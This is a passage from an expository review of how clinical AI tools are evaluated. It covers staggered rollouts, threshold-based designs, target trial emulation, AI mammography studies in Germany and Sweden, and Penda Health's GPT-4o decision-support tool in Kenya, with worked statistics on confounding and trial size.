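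The team compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold after launch with 28,462 in which a patient reached it at a hospital without the system. For the second group, they used stored data to work out when an alert would have fired. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for hospital, severity of illness and general trends over time, mortality was 16% lower with the alerts (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

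The first three hospitals received the system in random order, but the order for the other 16 depended on geography and on when the setup teams were available.

Patients who never reached the threshold can be used as a check, because a general improvement in care should have helped them too. Their mortality barely changed (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which supports the idea that the alerts lowered mortality. But their intensive care admissions fell by 6% (0.94, 0.89 to 0.99), so other things may also have been changing. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment that could explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broad shift in hospital culture. An earlier, much smaller randomised trial of a similar alert found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths or intensive care admissions.

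Kaiser Permanente's press release, *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020), goes further than the paper in one place, stating that the system "resulted in a lower mortality rate". Whatever caused the lower mortality, it was observed with the whole programme, which included remote nurses and round-the-clock rapid response nurses with no other patients. A hospital that buys only the software should not expect the same benefit.

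Staggering a tool's rollout across hospitals helps little if the period when only some of them have it is short. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepCARS in three smaller Korean hospitals with 164,761 admissions. After launch, ward cardiac arrests were 21% lower and hospital deaths 15% lower. In this study, that period fell only between 2023 and February 2024, so the main analysis left out calendar year, which makes the result close to a before-and-after comparison.

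When the team matched patients within the same hospital and year, deaths were still lower with the tool (risk ratio 0.71, 0.57 to 0.89), but the estimate for cardiac arrests became too imprecise to be useful (0.73, 0.40 to 1.32). The team also reported an E-value of 2.17 for deaths. An E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both the tool's use and the outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio *R* below 1:

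E = 1/*R* + √(1/*R* × (1/*R* − 1))

The reported E-value of 2.17 corresponds to the matched estimate of 0.71. An E-value is the minimum risk ratio a hidden factor would need with both use of the tool and the outcome to fully explain an estimate. The main estimate of 0.85 gives an E-value of only about 1.63, so a weaker hidden factor could explain it. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS. The randomised trial of the same tool finished recruiting in March 2026, though it was run in large university hospitals.

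### Patients just above and below a threshold

Many alerts fire when a score reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 65, a patient who scores 65.1 triggers an alert and one who scores 64.9 does not, though the two are almost equally ill. A regression discontinuity design estimates the alert's effect by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this design at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score on Epic's deterioration index reached 65, an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. The researchers took 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold, fitted a line to the outcomes on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at 65. The alert was associated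 with a drop of 10.4 percentage points (0.8 to 20.1) in the share of patients who had a cardiac arrest, moved to intensive care or needed the rapid response team.

The design assumes that nothing except the alert changes abruptly at 65. It would fail if staff could nudge scores across the line, if another hospital rule used the same cut-off, or if the alert itself changed the scores. Gallo and colleagues ran several checks:

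- They looked for an unusual number of patients just to one side of the threshold, a sign of manipulated scores, and found none.
- They tested whether age or existing illness jumped at 65, and neither did.
- They repeated the analysis on patients whose scores staff had never seen, and found no clear jump (an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from a 3.7-point fall to a 9.1-point rise).
- They varied the range of scores. With more than 9 points on each side, the confidence interval included no effect.

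The last check shows that the finding is fragile. The outcome is also questionable, because a bedside meeting that merely replaced a rapid response team call would count as an improvement. There was no clear change in deaths (−0.4 points, −6.4 to 5.6). The estimate applies only to patients with scores near 65, so a hospital cannot use it to predict the benefit for someone who scores 85.

### Target trial emulation

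Several of these errors are easier to avoid if analysts first write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then imitate it as closely as the records allow. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation. For a deterioration alert, the plan might read:

- **Patients:** adults on general wards whose score reaches the threshold for the first time.
- **Options compared:** staff see the alert, or the system hides it.
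- **Assignment:** random in the imagined trial. In the records, it depends on whether the ward had launched the tool, so the analysts adjust for differences between wards and over time.
- **Start of follow-up:** the moment the score reaches the threshold, in both groups.
- **Outcome:** death within 30 days, taken from the same source for everyone.
- **Analysis:** all patients with the alert switched on against all those with it off, whether or not staff responded.

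A plan like this would have ruled out the grouping in the non-randomised DeepCARS trial, because nobody can sort patients at the time of an alert by a response that comes hours later. But it cannot make up for information missing from the records. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* reviewed 200 emulations and found that only 37% listed possible unmeasured confounders. Only 10% had been registered in advance, and without registration it is hard to know how many analyses a team tried.

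### How often such estimates match trials

The best-known test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, which used US insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* reports that the researchers chose trials whose patients, treatments and outcomes they could identify in claims. The correlation between the results of the trials and those of the imitations was 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the claims data could imitate most closely, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

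Other emulations have done less well. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 pairs of trials and emulations, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their effect estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation most closely imitated the trial. On average, the emulations did not overestimate or underestimate effects, but the two estimates in a pair could differ widely.

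The reviewers also tested whether each pair differed by more than chance would explain. For a trial estimate *T* and an estimate from records *R*, with standard errors *s*<sub>T</sub> and *s*<sub>R</sub>:

Z = (*T* − *R*) / √(*s*<sub>T</sub>² + *s*<sub>R</sub>²)

A pair of studies agrees if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96, and 79% of the pairs did. Small studies can pass this test even when their estimates are far apart, because large standard errors make Z small. On a stricter test, which requires both studies to match on statistical significance, only 50% of the pairs agreed. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that 9 of 21 emulations both matched the trial on statistical significance and gave an estimate within the trial's confidence interval.

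These figures may not apply to an AI tool. RCT-DUPLICATE covered only drugs, as did 99 of the 106 pairs in the larger review, which included just two medical devices. Prescription records usually show who received a drug, but hospital records may not show whether a doctor read an alert. Hospitals also tend to introduce an AI tool along with staff training and new routines, which makes the tool's own effect harder to isolate.

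The analysts in the larger review also worked after the trial results had been published, so they could have known what answer to expect. A hospital deciding whether to keep a new tool has no trial result to guide it. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an earlier review of studies that used routine records and came out before the matching trials. Across its 16 comparisons, the studies' mortality estimates were about 31% more favourable to the treatments than those from the later trials.

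### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

Breast screening is a rare case where a rollout study of AI can be compared with a randomised trial on a similar question. In the countries where the two studies took place, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, which followed the introduction of an AI product called Vara at 12 German sites. The software marked some images as normal. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an image that the software rated highly suspicious, it prompted them to look again.

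The Swedish trial, MASAI, used another product, Transpara, to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each image and to highlight suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports those that appeared later.

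| | PRAIM, Germany | MASAI, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided which images got AI | Radiologists, image set by image set | Chance |
| Women with AI / without | 260,739 / 201,079 | 53,043 / 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI / without | 6.7 / 5.7 (adjusted) | 6.4 / 5.0 |
| Relative change in cancers found | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) | +29% (9 to 51) |
| Recalls for more tests per 1,000, with AI / without | 37.4 / 38.3 (adjusted) | 20.9 / 19.4 |
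| Cancers diagnosed between screenings per 1,000, with AI / without | Not yet known | 1.55 / 1.76 |
| Reading workload | No direct comparison | 44% fewer readings |

The German results depend heavily on adjustment. Radiologists could see in their worklist which images the AI had marked as normal. Some read those images with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better zoom functions. Images with a higher chance of cancer therefore ended up in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this from users during the study and had to replace their original analysis plan.

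The analysis gave the most weight to cases that could plausibly have been read either with or without AI, given the radiologists involved and whether the AI had marked the images as normal. Before weighting, AI was associated with about 8% more cancers found and with more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). After weighting, it was associated with 17.6% more cancers found and fewer recalls.

The team then ran a placebo analysis, in which the method should have found no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. The team took this as a sign that no bias remained, but an interval that wide is also consistent with a bias more than half the size of the main result.

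The adjusted German estimate is compatible with the Swedish one: the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios has a Z of about 0.9. The raw German figures would have given a Z of about 2, on the border of disagreement. This is encouraging but not strong proof that the adjustment worked, because the studies tested different products and different ways of working. In more than half of the German AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software.

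The studies also differ in which cancers account for the increase. In PRAIM, about 60% of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance (7.8%, −4.3 to 21.3). In MASAI, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, and the increase in invasive cancers was statistically significant. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

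Cancers that appear between screenings help show whether earlier detection matters, because a better test should leave fewer of them. In MASAI, the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more but did not establish a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women (−0.28 to 0.70). These cancers can also be counted in PRAIM after two to three years of follow-up, but the analysis will again have to adjust for the radiologists' choices. Neither study has shown whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

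### Randomising the rollout

A hospital that plans to introduce a tool in stages can turn the rollout into a stepped-wedge trial by randomising the order in which groups receive it. If it has licences for only half its clinicians, it can choose who gets them at random. Its ordinary records may supply the outcomes, so the extra work is mainly planning and analysis. Kaiser's setup teams could not work at every hospital at once, but its leaders might still have randomised the order among hospitals in the same area.

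Randomised quality improvement projects can be small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one at a single hospital with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. A warning in the record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks, compared with 22.5 for the other patients.

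#### Clinics or clinicians

The hospital should draw lots at a level that keeps the groups separate. Drawing by clinician, the level at which Penda Health allocated its tool in Kenya, gives more units to allocate than drawing by clinic, but colleagues may share what they learn. Drawing by ward can also let the groups influence each other. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a plan to introduce an alert in six hospital units one after another. Nurses there spend most of the day in one unit, but doctors visit many, so a doctor could carry habits from a unit with the alert to one without it.

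The number of units matters as much as the number of patients. Three clinics can start in only six possible orders, so even the most favourable result would have a 1 in 6 chance of arising from the draw alone. Eight clinics have 40,320 possible orders. Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, which reduces the information each one adds. In a simple trial with *m* patients per clinician and a correlation *ρ* between their results, the sample must grow by a factor of:

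1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 20 clinicians, 50 visits each and a correlation of 0.05 between visits with the same clinician, the design effect is 3.45, so the 1,000 visits provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Adding clinicians improves precision more than adding visits for the same clinicians.

#### Running the comparison

Before the draw, the hospital should write down the main outcome and the date the comparison will end. Analysts should then compare everyone by assigned group, including clinicians who never open the tool. Counting only active users would bring back the self-selection that the draw removed.

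*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends fixing the model's version and monitoring whether people follow their assignment. Members of the control group may use another AI product on their own, which would hide part of the effect. Fixing the version can be difficult with a commercial product. Vara's software was updated ten times during PRAIM, and three of those updates changed the AI models. If a hospital cannot postpone an update, it should record the update's date and report results from before and after it separately.

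*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional trials are too slow and rigid for clinical AI, partly because tools are updated. It calls for trials that are built into ordinary care and can adapt as a tool changes. It does not conclude that routine monitoring can replace trials, and it treats tracking a tool's performance as separate from estimating its effect on patients. A randomised rollout fits this approach well because the hospital can draw lots again for a major new version.

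#### Consent and ethics review

A research ethics board should see the plan before random assignment. In the United States, a project counts as research if its purpose is to produce knowledge that applies beyond the hospital; random assignment alone does not determine whether it is research. The project team should not decide this itself, especially if it hopes to publish.

Ethics boards have treated the studies in this section differently. Stanford's board decided that the threshold study was not research on human participants and exempted it from review. Kaiser's board reviewed and approved the staggered rollout. In Germany, the ethics committee approved PRAIM and waived individual consent, while the screening sites told women about the AI. Kim and colleagues obtained approval from each hospital's board before starting the randomised DeepCARS trial.

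US rules generally let a review board waive patients' consent if the study adds no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm patients' rights or welfare. An AI scribe that a doctor checks may meet these conditions, though recording the conversation can separately require the patient's permission. A system that changes treatment without a clinician's review would be much less likely to meet them. Further rules apply to testing a device that lacks the authorisation it needs for sale.

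Clinicians may be participants too, because the study measures their work. The hospital should tell them what it will record, whether managers can see individual results, and whether they can decline. Patients should be able to find out that the hospital is comparing two ways of working, even when the board does not require each of them to sign a form.

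## AI Consult in Kenya: one tool studied three ways

AI Consult is a decision-support tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it with the supplier of its record software. In 2025 Penda and outside researchers studied it with a user survey, a review of visit notes by independent physicians, and a randomised trial that followed patients for 14 days. Every user who answered the survey said the tool improved care, and the physicians found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had it. The trial showed no clear difference in how patients fared.

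### How the tool works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The officer records the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. As *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* explains, each time the officer leaves one of these fields, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The model's instructions include a summary of local guidelines and examples of problems that deserve a warning. The officer then sees one of three signals:

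- **Green:** a tick, meaning the model has no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell for a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up for a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can overrule any warning. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow warning about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but the tool flagged his raised heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

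An earlier version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians rated 31% of its answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

Physicians who reviewed the same version were more critical. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel check 1,469 uses. The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians included at least part of that advice in the final note in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), compared with 22% for beneficial advice.

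Part of that gap may come from how the panel counted adopted advice. The team audited the most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Such advice could count as adopted even if the clinician changed nothing. Still, the review shows that clinicians can rate a tool highly while adopting some of its harmful advice.

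### The survey

Penda gave the new version to about half its clinicians in January 2025 and surveyed them anonymously in April. Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 (63%) replied. All 36 said it improved the quality of their care, and 27 (75%) called the effect substantial. Between 47% and 84% of all 57 thought the effect was substantial, depending on the views of the 21 who did not reply.

For seven weeks before the survey, Penda's managers had promoted the tool and told clinicians how their use of it compared with their colleagues'. That may have encouraged favourable answers, even though the survey was anonymous. Satisfaction was more moderate, with 42% very satisfied and 58% somewhat satisfied. In their comments, users asked for advice that matched Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs, and some complained of too many prompts.

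Penda also surveyed clinicians without the tool, and 23 of 49 replied. Those who replied were less likely than the tool's users to say that the record system improved their care (p = 0.046). This comparison helps separate opinions of AI Consult from opinions of the record system, but everyone knew whether they had the tool. Clinicians also cannot know what they would have decided without it, and they often do not learn what happens to patients after a visit.

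### Physicians' review of the notes

The 2025 study compared visits at 15 clinics between 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 who did not. Its published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper's table add up to 39,579. The discrepancy probably comes from two swapped digits, because OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the tool group as 20,859 visits and the paper's table gives 20,589.

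A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the two lowest scores as errors. During the main study period, from March 1, the results were:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
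|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

These figures also imply that errors were common without the tool. Avoiding one treatment error per 13.9 visits lowers the error rate by about 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, the reviewers must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. The same calculation gives about 35% for diagnostic errors. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high starting rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the reported reductions. A high starting rate mainly affects absolute figures, such as OpenAI's estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda.

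The reviewers often disagreed. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error had kappa values of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would usually make a real effect look smaller, so it does not explain the reductions, but it does make the error rates uncertain.

A more serious limitation is that the reviewers never saw the patients. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in the care they gave, especially for the history. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 as a reviewer, and its ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (21.5%). They acknowledge that a language model may rate notes more highly when another language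 model has already checked them.

Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients did not answer these calls. Unplanned return visits were also similar, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

Some of these outcomes are poor measures of the quality of care. In a later analysis, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate medicine. The researchers suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they expected. A tool that prevented unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care and still lead more patients to go to another clinic.

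### The trial

The trial began on April 22, 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

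Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as failures, without knowing which group the clinician was in. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The team estimated an absolute effect of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more).

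The team lost touch with about 1% of patients, far fewer than in the 2025 study. But 61 of those it lost touch with were in the tool group and 29 were in the other group. Each group had only about 100 failures, so this small imbalance could have shifted the result slightly.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 8.6% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics, the group with more patients there will have a higher overall rate even if the tool has no effect.

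Suppose a trial takes place at two clinics, one of which has sicker patients:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 failures in 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 failures in 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 76 failures in 4,000 (1.9%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.75%) |

Failures are less common with the tool at each clinic but more common with it overall, because half the tool group but only a quarter of the control group attended the clinic with sicker patients. This is Simpson's paradox, and an adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

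Agweyu and colleagues do not publish the raw failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. Differences between clinicians may also have contributed. If a few officers in the tool group had many patients and many failures, they would raise the raw rate, but the adjusted model would give them less influence.

The adjusted estimate, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better guide to the tool's effect. It still does not establish a benefit, because its interval includes the possibility of no effect. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent findings would be, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the model therefore pulls its estimate towards the overall average.

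The 2025 study reduced this problem by dividing the clinicians within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but do not describe balancing them by clinic.

### Similar assignment, different outcomes

Penda also assigned clinicians at random in the 2025 study, in a way that the researchers call equivalent to randomising them within each clinic, so confounding is unlikely to explain the fall in errors. The two studies differ mainly in what they measured and in how hard Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool.

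| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with / without the tool | 57 / 49 | 52 / 51 |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and individual feedback from March | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Quality of notes | Fewer errors in all four categories | Better ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness |
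| Patients' health, with / without the tool | Not feeling better: 3.8% / 4.3% | Treatment failure: 2.2% / 2.0% |

The trial also found better notes. The panel rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were higher with the tool for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) and the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). The two studies' results agree on the outcome that both measured, and neither study found a clear difference in patients' health.

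#### The effect of coaching

In February 2025, Penda noticed that clinicians often ignored red warnings. It tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last signal in at least one category was still red. The share was 35% to 40% both among the tool's users and among clinicians for whom the software hid the warnings. From March, respected colleagues coached the users, and managers told each user how their rate compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among users and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

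The fall in treatment errors was 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) in February and 12.7% after the coaching began. For diagnostic errors it was 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) and then 16.0%. Coaching may have made the tool more effective, but the evidence is not strong, because the differences between the two periods have Z values of about 1.8 for treatment and 1.3 for diagnosis, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings in February, and clinicians gained practice, which could also explain some of the improvement.

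The main results of the 2025 study therefore reflect both the tool and an energetic campaign to get clinicians to use it. A clinic that only switches on the software should expect smaller effects. The trial is closer to that situation, which may have reduced any benefit to patients.

Learning may also have narrowed the gap between the trial's groups. During the 2025 study, the share of users' visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that these clinicians had begun to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. Any of them who then joined the trial's control group could have kept their new habits.

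### Why better notes may not improve patients' health

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the 2025 figures for visits without the tool, reviewers found treatment errors in more than half, but only 4.3% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, for example, counts as an error even though the cold will still clear up.

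Some benefits would also come too late to be counted. Finding an infant's heart defect, treating high blood pressure or avoiding antibiotic resistance could matter for decades without preventing a treatment failure in the next 14 days.

But the notes may also have improved more than the care. Clinicians in the trial could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, which could raise their ratings even if they changed little else. The researchers found no clear improvement in the particular decisions they examined. Among patients with a fever whom they assessed for antibiotic use, 42% received proper treatment with the tool and 46% without it (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55). Results for malaria drugs, high blood pressure and malnutrition were also inconclusive. Several of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

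*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers who read a patient's notes see the same improvement as doctors who examine the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was which.

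The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans. The error rate in the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

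For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from written records alone. They found that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points, while the physicians who had examined those patients found a reduction of 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The academic physicians may have been right in some cases, since they had more training and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure. But a reviewer with only the notes cannot know about a symptom that the health worker missed.

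The Nigerian study gives buyers a reason to have someone independently examine or interview a sample of patients when a seller's evidence comes from reviews of notes. It does not show that AI Consult had no real effect on care, because it used a different tool and its health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers.

### The review of 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also assessed 1,000 red alerts, the warnings that interrupt clinicians:

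| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The panel approved of about 92% of the alerts and had concerns about 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 responses unjustified. Since only 232 were outright rejections, at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least in part. The panel probably thought that many of them should have followed it more fully.

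These figures suggest that better advice alone might not have changed the trial's result much, because clinicians only partly used much of the good advice they already had. Agweyu and colleagues do expect newer models to outperform the GPT-4o version they tested.

The review covers only problems that the tool raised. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final treatment signal was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The signal's colour is therefore related to the quality of care, but a green signal does not mean that an independent physician would approve of the treatment.

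The review also does not settle whether the tool is safe for patients. Death or hospitalisation occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and the panel attributed none of these events to the tool. The odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the trial could have missed a large increase. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion warns against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

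### How large a trial would need to be

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The control group's rate was 2.0%, as planned, although they say that fewer failures than expected made the result less precise. The larger problem was the size of the effect they had hoped for, since few tools that only give advice could be expected to prevent half of all treatment failures.

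A fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would be a more plausible target, and it would still prevent 4 failures per 1,000 patients. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With these rates:

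*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300

That would be enough if the trial randomised individual patients. Randomising clinicians multiplies the number by the design effect. With 91 patients per clinician, as in the Kenyan trial, and a correlation of 0.01 between patients of the same clinician (the intracluster correlation), this is:

1 + (91 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.9

Each group would then need about 33,000 patients, or 66,000 in all, seven times as many as the trial analysed. A trial of that size would also need more than 700 clinicians, compared with 103 in this one. The correlation of 0.01 is an assumption. The team's own plan used a smaller factor of 1.5, which would reduce the requirement to about 26,000 patients per group.

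Running the same trial for longer would not solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.01, one clinician's patients provide at most as much information as 100 independent patients (1/0.01), however many the clinician sees. Fifty-one clinicians per group could therefore provide the equivalent of at most 5,100 independent patients, well short of 17,300. Penda would have to recruit other clinic networks or choose a design that compares each clinician's results with and without the tool, such as a stepped-wedge trial.

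Trials of rarer outcomes need even more patients. To detect a fall in death or hospitalisation from 0.4% to 0.3%, a trial would need about 55,000 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering. The team estimated from simulations that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients in total, and it decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, a senior member of the team, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

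### What each study justified

The survey gave Penda good reason to keep testing the tool and to fix the faults that users described. It could not show that care had improved, even though every respondent believed it had.

The 2025 study supported a stronger claim, that AI Consult and Penda's coaching together reduced the errors that physicians could find in notes. OpenAI funded the study and OpenAI staff helped analyse it, but the trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation, also found better notes. The 2025 study justified wider use to reduce errors in notes, along with a trial that measured patients' health, but it did not justify telling patients that they would recover faster.

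The trial's results suggest that a large reduction in treatment failures is unlikely, though a small one is possible. A clinic network could reasonably use the trial to support buying the tool for better records, particularly as the model cost only about 4 cents per patient, excluding software, training and support. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. A health ministry that wanted to reduce complications or deaths would still have no evidence that AI Consult does so.

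## Deciding whether to adopt without a trial

Penda Health could test AI Consult in a randomised trial because it had 16 clinics, outside researchers and funding from the Gates Foundation. Most buyers of clinical AI have fewer resources. They can wait for someone else's trial, run a smaller one, or adopt the tool on weaker evidence.

Few people in this debate want a trial for every tool or for none. They mostly disagree about which tools need a trial, and what kind. In a *Nature Medicine* article summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg call for more randomised trials and other prospective studies, with outcomes that matter to patients. Wiens does not want to slow innovation, according to ICT&health. Fosset and colleagues criticise conventional trials but still want some kind of trial before hospitals adopt a novel or high-risk model.

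### Arguments for a trial first

Without random assignment, the error in an estimate can be larger than the tool's effect, so Fosset and colleagues do not accept tracking deaths after launch as proof of benefit. A control group does not fully solve this problem. In the review of 16 comparisons, treatments looked about 31% better at preventing death in studies of routine records than in later trials. A bias that large could account for the whole fall in mortality with Kaiser Permanente's alert.

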